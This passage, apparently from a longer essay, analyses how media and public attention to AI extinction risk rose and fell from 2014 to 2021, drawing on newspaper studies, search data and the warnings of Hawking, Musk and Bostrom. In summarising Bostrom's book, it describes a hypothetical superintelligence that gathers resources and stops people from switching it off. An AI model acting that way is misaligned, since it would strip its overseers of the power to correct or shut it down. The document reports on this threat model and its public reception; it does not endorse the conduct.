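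But programmers have professional reasons to read about AI, and most of these posts probably had nothing to do with extinction. The count is good evidence that ChatGPT changed how much people in the industry talked about AI, but very little evidence about the wider public's fears.

### Three decades of newspaper coverage

The longest series comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017). Fast and Horvitz collected more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers rated how hopeful or gloomy each paragraph was and marked which hopes and concerns from a list appeared in it.

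AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Hopeful articles outnumbered gloomy ones by about two or three to one throughout. The share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period.

This is a share of AI articles, so growing interest in AI can't explain it. Few other measures separate alarm about AI from interest in AI.

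There were only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a handful of articles could noticeably change a year's figure. The researchers also counted a concern if just one of three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about 19% of the paragraphs it picked out were wrong. If the error rate were the same for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. Requiring two workers to agree removed the false alarms about military uses but missed 41% of the real cases.

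To check whether the trend extended beyond the New York Times, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Fear of losing control rose on Reddit too. About 80% of the posts the program flagged were flagged correctly. Reddit's users are not a representative sample of the public, but they are a different group from the newspaper's journalists, so the agreement is some evidence of a wider trend.

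AI coverage had been growing for about four years when Hawking published his warning in 2014, so he can't have started that growth. Fast and Horvitz suggest two possible causes, the revival of neural networks (the technique behind most modern AI) and a front-page story about a 2009 meeting at Asilomar in California on AI's long-term effects. Horvitz had co-written the report on that meeting, so the second suggestion calls for a little caution.

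The number of articles about AI in the Guardian, the New York Times, Wired and Gizmodo nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, peaked in 2018 and then declined, in data that run to May 2021. Xian and colleagues note that the tone also became more critical over time. More than half of the articles mentioned biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or misinformation, and such mentions grew more common over the decade. *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data* (Nguyen, 2023) used the same four categories and found explicit mentions of risk in 47% of articles about AI. These mentions became less frequent in 2020 and 2021, according to the summary in *Setting the AI Agenda*.

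This decline may not mark the end of the first wave, because extinction isn't one of the four categories. If a newspaper replaced every article about biased algorithms with one about AI causing human extinction, its measured risk coverage would fall.

After ChatGPT's release, articles about generative AI came in bursts. Those about companies' new products spiked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023, just after Google and Microsoft announced chatbots. Articles on regulation and security spiked in the week of 7 May, after the White House met the heads of AI companies. Xian and colleagues offer the announcements and the meeting only as possible explanations. Still, the timing of the bursts suggests that the press was excited about the products about three months before it turned to governing them.

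### Did extinction crowd out other worries in 2023?

In the summer of 2023, many critics complained that talk of extinction was distracting people from the harm AI was already doing. This is plausible under the public arenas model, which treats attention as scarce. Late that year, a researcher in AI governance tested the claim using data on Google searches from January 2022 onwards.

His model assumes that interest in some other topic, such as copyright, depends on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally, and unknown factors. Interest in existential risk depends in turn on interest in AI and on other unknown factors. As an equation,

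*T = a + b × X + c × A + e*

where *T* is searches for the topic, *X* is searches for existential risk, *A* is searches for AI and *e* stands for everything else. The number of interest is *b*. If extinction crowds out the topic, *b* should be negative. Including *A* matters because a new chatbot could raise searches for everything to do with AI at once, which would make extinction look as if it had helped the other topics.

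He estimated *b* for 14 topics, people and organisations concerned with present harms. For ten of them, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The other four were:

| Searches for | Effect of a rise of one standard deviation in *X* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 standard deviations | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
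| Emily Bender, a linguist critical of AI hype | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |

A standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies. An increase of 0.3 standard deviations would lift searches from their median to about the 62nd percentile, which the author calls a relatively weak effect. Two of the four effects are negative and two are positive, so there is no general pattern of crowding out.

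The author didn't put much weight on this. He wrote that the model was certainly inaccurate, because other causes probably affected both kinds of search. He considered searches for copyright nearly uninformative, since people make them for many reasons unrelated to AI. He also disclosed that he was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. He checked the model by testing whether interest in existential risk raised searches for people who warn about it. It did for four of the five he named, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but not for the researcher Paul Christiano.

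Google Trends data are also noisy, and random error in *X* tends to pull estimates of *b* towards zero, so some real effects could have been hidden among the ten. The analysis is probably enough to reject the idea that extinction drained attention from everything else, but it can't rule out smaller effects on particular topics.

Searches for existential risk rose in the spring of 2023 and fell back towards their average within months, while interest in most of the other topics stayed level or grew.

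### Where the measures agree

| Period | What the records show | Evidence of a wave |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Fear of losing control grows in the New York Times and on Reddit | A rise, but the series stop too soon to show a fall |
| 2016–2021 | AI coverage peaks in 2018 in four outlets; "existential risk" articles turn upwards around 2017 or 2018 | Conflicting |
| 2022–2023 | Searches, news and Hacker News posts all jump; searches for existential risk then fall back | Strong |
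| Summer 2025 | Searches for "AI risk" jump on one day and collapse on another | Probably an artefact |
| September 2026 | Searches, page views, posts and book sales all rise steeply | A clear rise; a fall needs later data |

The measures agree best on the 2022–2023 wave, the only one for which they show both a rise and a fall. Even for that wave, they partly tracked different things, since the news and Hacker News counts covered AI in general and only the searches were specifically about existential risk.

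Searches, page views, news archives and social media all show attention rising in September 2026, and most of these records concern extinction directly. The sizes of the increases can't be used to rank them. A rise of more than 51 times in one search phrase doesn't show five times as much new attention as a tenfold rise in page views, because the phrase may have started from almost nothing. The comparison with spring 2023 is also less certain than it feels, though Wikipedia page views are the best evidence that September 2026 was bigger.

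The findings for 2016–2021 may conflict less than they appear to. Four outlets could have printed fewer articles about AI after 2018 while the rest of the English-language press used the phrase "existential risk" more often. Nerlich's count is also not adjusted for the size of the archive, which may have been growing.

Whether each trough in attention was higher than the last depends on whether attention is measured in absolute terms or as a share of interest in AI. In absolute terms, each trough probably was higher, at least after the first two waves. The number of articles in Nexis rose after the first wave, when a decline might have been expected, and searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" were growing steadily in 2025 on either side of the strange plateau. But interest in AI as a whole grew enormously over the same years. If, for example, one in 1,000 searches about AI concerned extinction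 before a wave and one in 2,000 did so afterwards, while AI searches grew tenfold, searches about extinction would be five times as common as before but half as large a share of all AI searches.

The New York Times series on loss of control is the only long one that tracks a share of this kind, and it rose between the 1980s and 2016. No comparable series covers the troughs after 2015 and after 2023, so it is still unclear whether Downs's claim about a rising baseline holds for AI.

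## The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Newspapers had been writing more about AI for about four years when several famous people began to warn that it might end humanity. Their warnings came every few months from May 2014 to July 2015, and many were more careful than the headlines about them.

### Hawking's article and Bostrom's book

The first warning appeared in The Independent on 1 May 2014 as *Stephen Hawking*. The headline named only Hawking, but his co-authors were the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Haggstrom (2014), in *Transcendence trailer*, noticed that the text closely resembled an earlier one by Tegmark and guessed that Tegmark had written it.

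The four used the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, to introduce the dangers of AI. Armies might soon have weapons that choose their own targets. Later, AI might make the economy much richer but also badly disrupt it. Further off, machines might keep improving their own design until nobody could control them. Their main complaint was that people were neglecting these dangers. They wrote that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, nobody would just promise to leave the lights on, but people were treating AI about that casually.

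Moss (2014), writing for Cambridge's philosophers, accurately described the article as a call for more research. The article also mentioned Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as one example of recent progress, which led TechRadar to run the headline *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*.

That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which set out a full argument for the fear. A machine able to improve its own design might go from below human ability to far above it very quickly. Almost any goal would give such a machine reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. For example, a machine built only to win a game is less likely to win if someone unplugs it. People therefore need a way to control the machine before they build it, and Bostrom worried that finding one would take longer than building the machine. He also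 expected little warning, because the difference between a village idiot's brain and a genius's may be small.

The book became a New York Times best-seller, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015). Admirers compared it to *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that alerted Americans to the dangers of pesticides. But Bostrom himself wrote that many of its points were "probably wrong" and added in a note that he didn't know which ones.

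Little of that doubt reached the headlines. Slate ran an excerpt as "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines", one of several articles that *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014) collected for a discussion site. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk* (2014) said that the book "involves a robot uprising". The superintelligence Bostrom describes wouldn't need a robot body, because it could do most of its damage through an internet connection.

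### Musk's tweet and his answer at MIT

On 3 August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Users shared or favourited the tweet thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. The book's American edition was still four weeks away, as East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) pointed out, so most of those users can't have read the book.

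In a second tweet, Musk hoped that humans weren't just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but he called this "increasingly probable". A boot loader is a small program that starts a bigger one. Raw Story's *Increasingly probable that artificial intelligence will be more dangerous than nukes* (2014) combined the two tweets into a claim he made in neither. Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014) described the tweets correctly, but its headline replaced "AI" with "robots".

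Musk spoke about AI again on 24 October, when an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked for his views on it. He said that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was "probably that". He suggested some regulation, perhaps national and international, then compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". The headline of Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) left out the guess and the "probably". Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI* reported that he wanted regulation to prevent machines from enslaving humanity, but in the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, his reason was to keep people from doing "something very foolish".

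The International Business Times headline *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* presented Elon Musk as ranking AI above the two biggest scares of autumn 2014. Reporters were only partly to blame for the alarm, because Musk himself had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon."

### Hawking's interview

Stephen Hawking made his most quoted statement on AI when the BBC asked him about his new speech software, which Intel had built and which learned to suggest his next word. He said that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself faster than humans could evolve. The BBC published *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* on 2 December 2014. The headline kept "could", but the opening sentence omitted both "could" and "full". There, the BBC reported him as saying that efforts to create thinking machines "pose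 a threat to our very existence".

City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking* described this as a "robot revolution", and RNZ's *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014) reported the warning in New Zealand the next morning. The BBC also quoted a dissenter, Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time".

### Puerto Rico and the January letter

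The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and others had founded in 2014, hosted a meeting of AI researchers, economists, lawyers and people who worked on AI safety in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers admitted no journalists and forbade anyone to repeat, without permission, what others had said, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). One session, whose speakers included Bostrom and Musk, was about superintelligence. The others were about jobs, law, and how and when people might build human-level AI.

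On 11 January the Future of Life Institute released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and on avoiding "potential pitfalls", but didn't mention extinction. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported that the letter had over 70 signatories on the first day. The total later passed 8,000.

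The letter was mild enough to be signed by people who disagreed about almost everything else. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, signed it, although Khatchadourian reports that Etzioni called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". The thousands of signatures therefore don't show how many people thought AI might kill everyone.

The technology site CNET covered this appeal for research in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). Statt began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he said it was decades away. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked CNET and the BBC for not quoting any of the researchers behind the letter. It also predicted that readers would tire of the same doomsday quotations from Musk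 and Hawking.

### Money, Gates and autonomous weapons

Musk also pledged ten million dollars in grants for AI safety research. Khatchadourian writes that academics applied for the money instead of mocking him, which suggests that the subject had become more respectable. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, recommended Bostrom's book and asked during a talk in China how people could "not see what a huge challenge this is". Khatchadourian presents Gates as suggesting that AI could threaten humanity, but the quoted words could also have come from someone worried mainly about jobs.

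In the last big letter of the wave, in July 2015, more than 1,000 researchers in AI and robotics asked the United Nations to support a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which attack without a person choosing the target. Musk, Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky signed it, according to The Conversation's *Open letter*. This was a different concern from the earlier ones, since people can want such a ban without believing that AI will ever escape human control.

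The press mixed the two subjects anyway. The Sunday Times, which Nerlich quotes, added Hawking's December warning about the end of the human race to its report on the weapons letter. eTeknix went further and presented the January letter as a plea to the military.

### Why these warnings spread

Only Hawking's article came early enough to have started the alarm, and even that came after AI coverage had begun to grow. The later warnings could at most have added to it. The other two checks give a more mixed result:

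| Warning | Did people notice it in particular? | Comparable events |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking's article | Partly; a film on the theme was in cinemas | Tegmark's similar text, without Hawking's name |
| *Superintelligence* | Partly; Musk publicised it before its American release | Decades of writing about the same danger |
| Musk's tweet and MIT answer | Yes; headlines quoted him | His milder remark on television in June 2014 |
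| Hawking's interview | Yes; it was news abroad within a day | His May article, which also made news |
| January letter | Partly; Hawking and Musk had signed it | The 2009 Asilomar meeting, which also made news |
| Musk's grant, Gates's comment | Hard to separate from the rest | No close match |
| Weapons letter | Yes, but as a story about weapons | No close match |

AI risk probably drew public attention in 2014 and 2015 because the people giving the warnings were famous enough to make the news, Bostrom's book supplied an argument, and progress in AI gave people a reason to discuss it then.

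One argument that the speakers' fame drew the attention is that their ideas were old. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had described machines designing better machines, and by 2005 a small institute in Silicon Valley was dedicated to the subject. Hawking's interview contained almost nothing that he and his co-authors hadn't written in May, so it made news mostly because he was the one speaking. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, argues that popularisers of science are nearly always physicists because physicists can reel off grand visions of the future. He adds that the AI safety movement mostly fits this pattern, though it also includes some rich industrialists.

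Fame can't fully explain the attention these warnings received. In June 2014 Musk told the television channel CNBC that he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome" in AI, a remark that later reports mention only in passing. He was just as famous then as in August, but he hadn't yet mentioned nuclear weapons or demons. Celebrities weren't necessary for press coverage either. The Asilomar meeting made a front page without them, and when Cambridge's centre for existential risk opened in 2012, some British tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies".

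The book's contribution is harder to see. It gave reporters and sceptics something to examine besides a celebrity's opinion, but it can't have prompted Hawking's article, and Musk was already worried before he recommended it. His tweet probably helped to sell the book.

The progress came from deep learning, in which a network of simple units learns patterns from huge amounts of data. It began to work much better around 2010, once researchers had more data and cheap video-game processors. In 2013 the London company DeepMind published results for a system that learned to play seven Atari games with no instruction except to raise its score. It beat all earlier programs in six of the games and was better than humans in three. Google bought the company weeks later, reportedly for half a billion dollars.

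This passes the check on timing, but progress alone didn't cause alarm at other times. IBM's computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 without setting off anything similar. Hawking and his co-authors didn't mention deep learning either. Their examples were self-driving cars, voice assistants and a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

Deep learning probably mattered more because it changed researchers' minds. Bart Selman, a computer scientist who helped organise the 2009 meeting, told Khatchadourian that people there found the long-term questions interesting but thought "it's not going to happen". Six years later, he and many colleagues signed the January letter, which gave reporters AI researchers to quote as well as physicists and businessmen.

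### What AI researchers replied

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known reply, saying he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Others agreed that the problem was remote. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI pioneer at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away", and a philosophical commentary, WGBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), said that nobody had built anything as intelligent as an amoeba.

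The comparison with Mars implies that the danger is distant and that people can deal with it once it gets closer. A settlement on Mars would fill up slowly and in full view. Bostrom argued that AI might give less warning, because progress could look slow until researchers were one step from building a machine far more capable than they were.

Russell replied to the claim that the risk was distant with a story about nuclear physics. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next day, was annoyed, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out on a walk. The story shows that an expert can be proved wrong within a day, but not how often that happens, since anyone can pick a case in which the sceptic was wrong.

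In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, predicted that it would take at least twenty years of work to build a machine that could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the system only associated objects with words and didn't understand what it saw.

Futurism's *What is AI?* argues that even if the danger was decades off, the safety research might take decades too. It adds that most AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico expected human-level AI before 2060. Researchers who attend a conference on the future of AI may expect human-level AI sooner than their colleagues do.

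Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, made a better objection than that superintelligent machines were far off. In a discussion with Tegmark in 2017, after the wave had passed, he said it was too early to start research on safeguards because nobody knew what form such a machine would take. Tegmark answered within days, in IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, that not knowing exactly what will go wrong is no reason to stop thinking about it. This is a fair defence of thinking about the risks, but it doesn't show that early research on safeguards would apply to the machines people eventually built.

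The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more interested in why the story spread. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) compared it to an urban legend, which combines some scientific plausibility with a punch line that makes people shudder. He may have been right about why it spread whether or not the danger was real, since true and false warnings can spread for the same reasons.

### What remained

The wave brought new money and institutions, though the centres at Oxford and Cambridge are older than it. Bostrom's institute at Oxford received $1.5 million from Musk for a policy unit. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In December 2015 he, Musk and others announced OpenAI as a billion-dollar non-profit that would share its findings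 with everyone.

The January letter also came with a list of research priorities, which included computer security, methods of proving that software is correct, economics and law. The list gave academics ways to work on AI safety without endorsing Bostrom's conclusions. Bostrom told Khatchadourian he feared that practical worries such as privacy and driverless cars would "swallow up" the longer-term ones, though he conceded that linking the two might be useful.

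Coverage also continued to feature pictures of robots. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), one of the more sober reports on the letter, had a photograph of a humanoid robot called Roboy. CNET's report showed an ape-like robot called Charlie. *And just how do you stop every government or scientist from doing the thing you fear most?* (2015) preserves the caption, which suggested that Charlie might be "a stepping stone toward humanity's destruction". Even Imperial College London put a robot beside Hawking on a page introducing a less pessimistic professor, as Ingram shows in *Professor Murray Shanahan replies Stephen Hawking*. Musk's demon image also lasted, and Nerlich quotes a Financial Times columnist who used it again in October 2017 to report that a DeepMind program had taught itself the board game Go.

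## Why attention to extinction risk receded between 2016 and 2021

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Newspapers wrote much more about AI over the next few years. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* cites Austrian research in which about 40% of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came in the final year. But no warning about extinction set off a new wave of attention to that risk in these years.

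### What five American newspapers printed

For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Chuan, Tsai and Cho searched five newspapers' coverage from January 2009 to 16 September 2018 for "artificial intelligence". They report a total of 2,485 articles, but their counts for the individual newspapers add up to 2,211. The difference of 274 equals their count for the Los Angeles Times, so they may have counted those articles twice. On either total, most of the articles came from the New York Times.

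Three graduate students coded a random sample of 399 articles, drawn in proportion to each year's output. Based on the published percentages, the sample included 10 articles from 2014, 24 from 2015, 67 from 2016 and 123 from 2017. AI coverage therefore grew roughly fivefold in the two years after the first wave.

At least one benefit of AI appeared in 52.9% of the articles and at least one risk in 47.6%. The risks mentioned most often were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and privacy. Business was the main topic of 143 articles, and threats were the main topic of 34. The students also rated on a three-point scale how specifically each article discussed a risk. Job losses and misuse scored high, while threats to human existence scored low.

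The share of articles that touched on threats peaked in 2018, around the time that Nerlich's count of articles on existential risk began to rise, which doesn't fit the idea of a retreat. "Threat" may cover more than extinction, and the 2014 share is based on only 10 articles, so a single article changes it by ten percentage points. Still, extinction may have receded only in comparison with the rest of AI news. The question is why it stayed a small and vague part of a subject that was growing so fast.

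### Nothing had happened yet

The simplest explanation is that AI hadn't done anything like what the warnings described. AlphaGo startled people, but it could only play Go. Journalists still had no victims to interview, which would also explain why their articles were vague about threats to human existence.

Officials reasoned in much the same way. The Obama administration held a series of events on AI in 2016, and the Future of Life Institute reported that many speakers wanted to focus on short-term concerns. The White House published its conclusions on 12 October, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", according to an extract in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence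 Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian organisation that studies how to keep superhuman AI under control.

The committee argued that sensible policies for the next few years would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. That was a reasonable argument for an official to make, but it gave journalists no new policy on extinction to report. The headline of Mlot (2016), in *White House*, was that readers should not "worry about killer robots".

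President Obama told Wired that most people weren't spending much time worrying about the singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control. He said they wanted to know whether a machine would take their job (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2016). Hillary Clinton wrote in her 2017 memoir that her visits to Silicon Valley had alarmed her, and that her staff dreaded her bringing up "the rise of the robots" in Iowa. Her staff evidently thought voters wouldn't share her concern.

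### Other stories and other worries

Another explanation is that more immediate AI scandals drew attention away from extinction risk. In March 2018 the press reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used data from millions of Facebook profiles for political campaigns. The same month, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Studies of biased algorithms and inaccurate facial recognition also made news. Consistent with this explanation, Chuan and colleagues found that the share of AI articles touching on ethics rose from 8.1% in 2017 to 26.8% in 2018.

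But the share of articles about threats rose in 2018, when it should have fallen if coverage of ethics had displaced coverage of threats. This explanation also doesn't easily account for 2020 and 2021, when explicit mentions of biased data, surveillance and similar risks became less frequent in Nguyen's data.

Political news outside AI is an even weaker explanation for the early years. Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016 and Donald Trump won the presidency that November, and both stories filled the news for years. Yet AI coverage multiplied over the same period, so they evidently didn't crowd it out. Musk's warnings had also made headlines in 2014, during an Ebola epidemic. Covid-19 is a more plausible explanation because it took over daily life as well as the news, but it can't explain the decline before 2020.

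### Researchers who dismissed the fear

Prominent AI researchers continued to call the fear far-fetched. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* criticised journalists for quoting the same few sceptics, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, and leaving out leading researchers who were worried. A few researchers could greatly influence coverage, since research cited in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in both the United States and Britain.

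However, Ng and others had been just as dismissive during the first wave, and it had happened anyway. Holden Karnofsky also argued in a May 2016 essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that researchers were less sceptical than the press suggested. He and his colleagues at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy spoke to 25 of the 35 researchers they approached. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of those researchers hadn't thought much about the question. A few well-known researchers whom Karnofsky suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk, so his sample probably underrepresents sceptics.

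The doubters may have influenced governments more than readers. The White House report relied on what it called a consensus among private-sector experts that general, human-level AI was at least decades away.

### The case against publicity

Many of the people who took the danger most seriously avoided publicity and wrote down their reasons. In his essay, Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy. He saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within twenty years. But he thought that publicizing the risks could do harm, and already had to some degree.

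Karnofsky worried that publicity would lead to exaggerated stories and then to premature regulation, and that AI researchers who opposed the regulation would become hostile to any discussion of the risks. That hostility would be especially harmful because he wanted leading AI researchers to do much of the safety work. He planned to fund research and fellowships instead of seeking publicity. His colleague Daniel Dewey admitted in *Potential risks from advanced AI* that growing the research field might not be the right strategy, but said that it at least gave them something to measure.

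The Centre for Effective Altruism had a more general theory, that mass media distort ideas as they spread them. The Centre promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. Kerry Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, compared mass media to the children's game in which a message gets garbled as players whisper it down a line. His example was the idea that some people could do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary. Newspapers printed this as "Join Wall Street. Save the world," without the many conditions philosophers had attached.

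A garbled message can do more harm than no message. Suppose a crude article about killer robots reaches a thousand people, a hundred of whom would have accepted a careful version of the argument. If the article leaves half of that hundred thinking the whole subject is silly, fewer people will ever take it seriously, even though more have heard of it. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* therefore favours long conversations and conferences. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* concluded that the model "pulls away from spreading ideas through mass media". The media policy formally dates from 2017, but *Revisiting EA's media policy* says it probably applied unofficially well before then.

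These ideas concerned effective altruism as a whole, but people working on AI safety thought along similar lines. *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes their predominant view as being that only research was useful for the moment, and that even approaching elites should wait. It lists several reasons:

- Nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe, so campaigners would have little to ask for. Working on AI safety in 2017 was like working on climate change in 1900.
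- Regulation might restrain the careful developers and leave the field to the careless ones.
- The autonomous weapons that campaigners could try to ban might not be clearly harmful on balance.

The blogger who collected these answers wasn't convinced. He thought the main developers could already start to coordinate, and that rules on autonomous weapons might build institutions that would be useful later. He also doubted that careful, friendly outreach had to polarise people. In *Does AI Safety Need More of a Grassroots?* (2017), he had asked whether governments needed public pressure to act. A reader replied that a mass movement might antagonise AI researchers, that the problem was unusually hard to explain, and that a young field could still learn a lot from research.

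Others worried that warnings would draw attention to AI's power. *To play devil's advocate is increasing everyone's appreciation of the risk* suggested that governments told of a dangerous technology might start an arms race to get it. A reply argued that so many people already cared about AI in general that a few warnings would add little. *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (2017) argued that the term "AI risk" hindered constructive discussion, and that people should talk about "AI accidents" more often.

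Some dissent came from outside these circles, including *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, by a writer who had argued since 2002 that the public should learn about AI and control its development democratically.

The argument that campaigners had nothing to ask for was probably the best of these, but it was also a reason to prepare some requests, which few people did. In the discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, held after attention surged in 2023, participants recalled that the field had been tiny and that some of its thinkers had discouraged broad outreach. One said that policy proposals would have gone out of date every couple of years. Another suggested that many people had expected AI to advance so quickly that public opinion would never matter, though a participant who replied doubted that this was the main reason. These recollections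 are weaker evidence than the documents from 2016 and 2017, because people tend to remember a surprise as more predictable than it was.

### Did their restraint keep the public quiet?

The dates fit this explanation, since Karnofsky's warning and the fidelity model both appeared soon after the first wave. But plenty of publicity still went ahead, and none of it started a new wave. More than 100 researchers and other experts agreed on 23 principles for AI at a conference in Asilomar in early 2017, according to The Ink's *Debating the Potential Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). That August the Future of Life Institute published another letter on autonomous weapons, which Musk signed and the Washington Post covered. Campaigners against such weapons also made the short film "Slaughterbots". In December 2018 Vox published a long case for taking the threat to humanity seriously, and the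 EA Handbook (2020) later directed readers to it in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*.

*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains that MIRI turned towards policy and communications in 2023 because ChatGPT and other developments had made extinction easier to discuss. By spring 2024, broad public communication and policy change were its top priority, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). In this case, at least, attention rose before the publicity campaign began, and the same campaign might have had less success in 2018.

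Restraint may still have had an effect. Open Philanthropy had a lot of money and good contacts, and a sustained campaign could have done more than an occasional letter or article.

### Five events that didn't start a wave

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called such talk "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". The quarrel is good evidence that famous messengers aren't enough to hold public attention on extinction risk. It had conflict and an alarming claim too, but nothing new about AI. Musk had been giving much the same warning since 2014, and readers could enjoy the row without thinking about extinction.

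In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text a user gave it. The company held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news or spam, then released it in stages until November. OpenAI was calling its own product too dangerous to publish, but the danger was misuse by humans rather than extinction. Most people couldn't try the full version while GPT-2 was in the news, and no disaster followed its release.

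Stuart Russell, one of Hawking's co-authors in 2014, published *Human Compatible* in October 2019. He argued that machines should be uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction. Because he was a leading AI researcher, his concern was good evidence against the complaint that only outsiders worried. But his book wasn't tied to any event. Bostrom's 2014 book wasn't either, but at that time the idea that AI could cause human extinction was still new to most newspaper readers.

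The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice* in March 2020. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. But AI was only one of several dangers in the book. That same month, the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic, which gave readers a more urgent catastrophe to think about.

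OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and it wrote much better than GPT-2. A participant in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* recalled that it surprised most people while Covid was distracting and disorienting them. GPT-3 also had few users, because OpenAI at first gave access only to people it picked from a waiting list. The list can't have been the only obstacle, because no wave of public attention followed when OpenAI dropped it in November 2021. GPT-3 was mainly a tool for programmers, and most other people had little reason to sign up.

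### Which explanations carry most weight

The lack of a new and visible event is the strongest of these explanations. Only it covers the whole period and also fits the vague newspaper articles and the reasoning at the White House. But it is hard to disprove, because one can always say that an event wasn't new or visible enough if it failed to start a wave. A wave did start in 2014, even though the public couldn't try a superhuman machine then either. The idea was new to many people at the time, which may have made up for the lack of anything to see, but Musk didn't have that advantage in 2017.

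Covid probably reduced the attention that Ord's book and GPT-3 received. But GPT-3 was also hard to access and hard to use for most of the pandemic, so nobody can say how much attention it would have received without Covid. The evidence that other AI stories drew attention away from extinction risk is weak.

People worried about AI held back partly because they thought advanced AI was far off and there was nothing yet to demand, so their restraint can't be separated from the lack of a dramatic advance. The sceptical researchers and the White House also thought advanced AI was far off. One such advance could have undermined all three positions at once, so their separate effects on public attention probably can't be measured.

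## The surge after ChatGPT, November 2022 to December 2023

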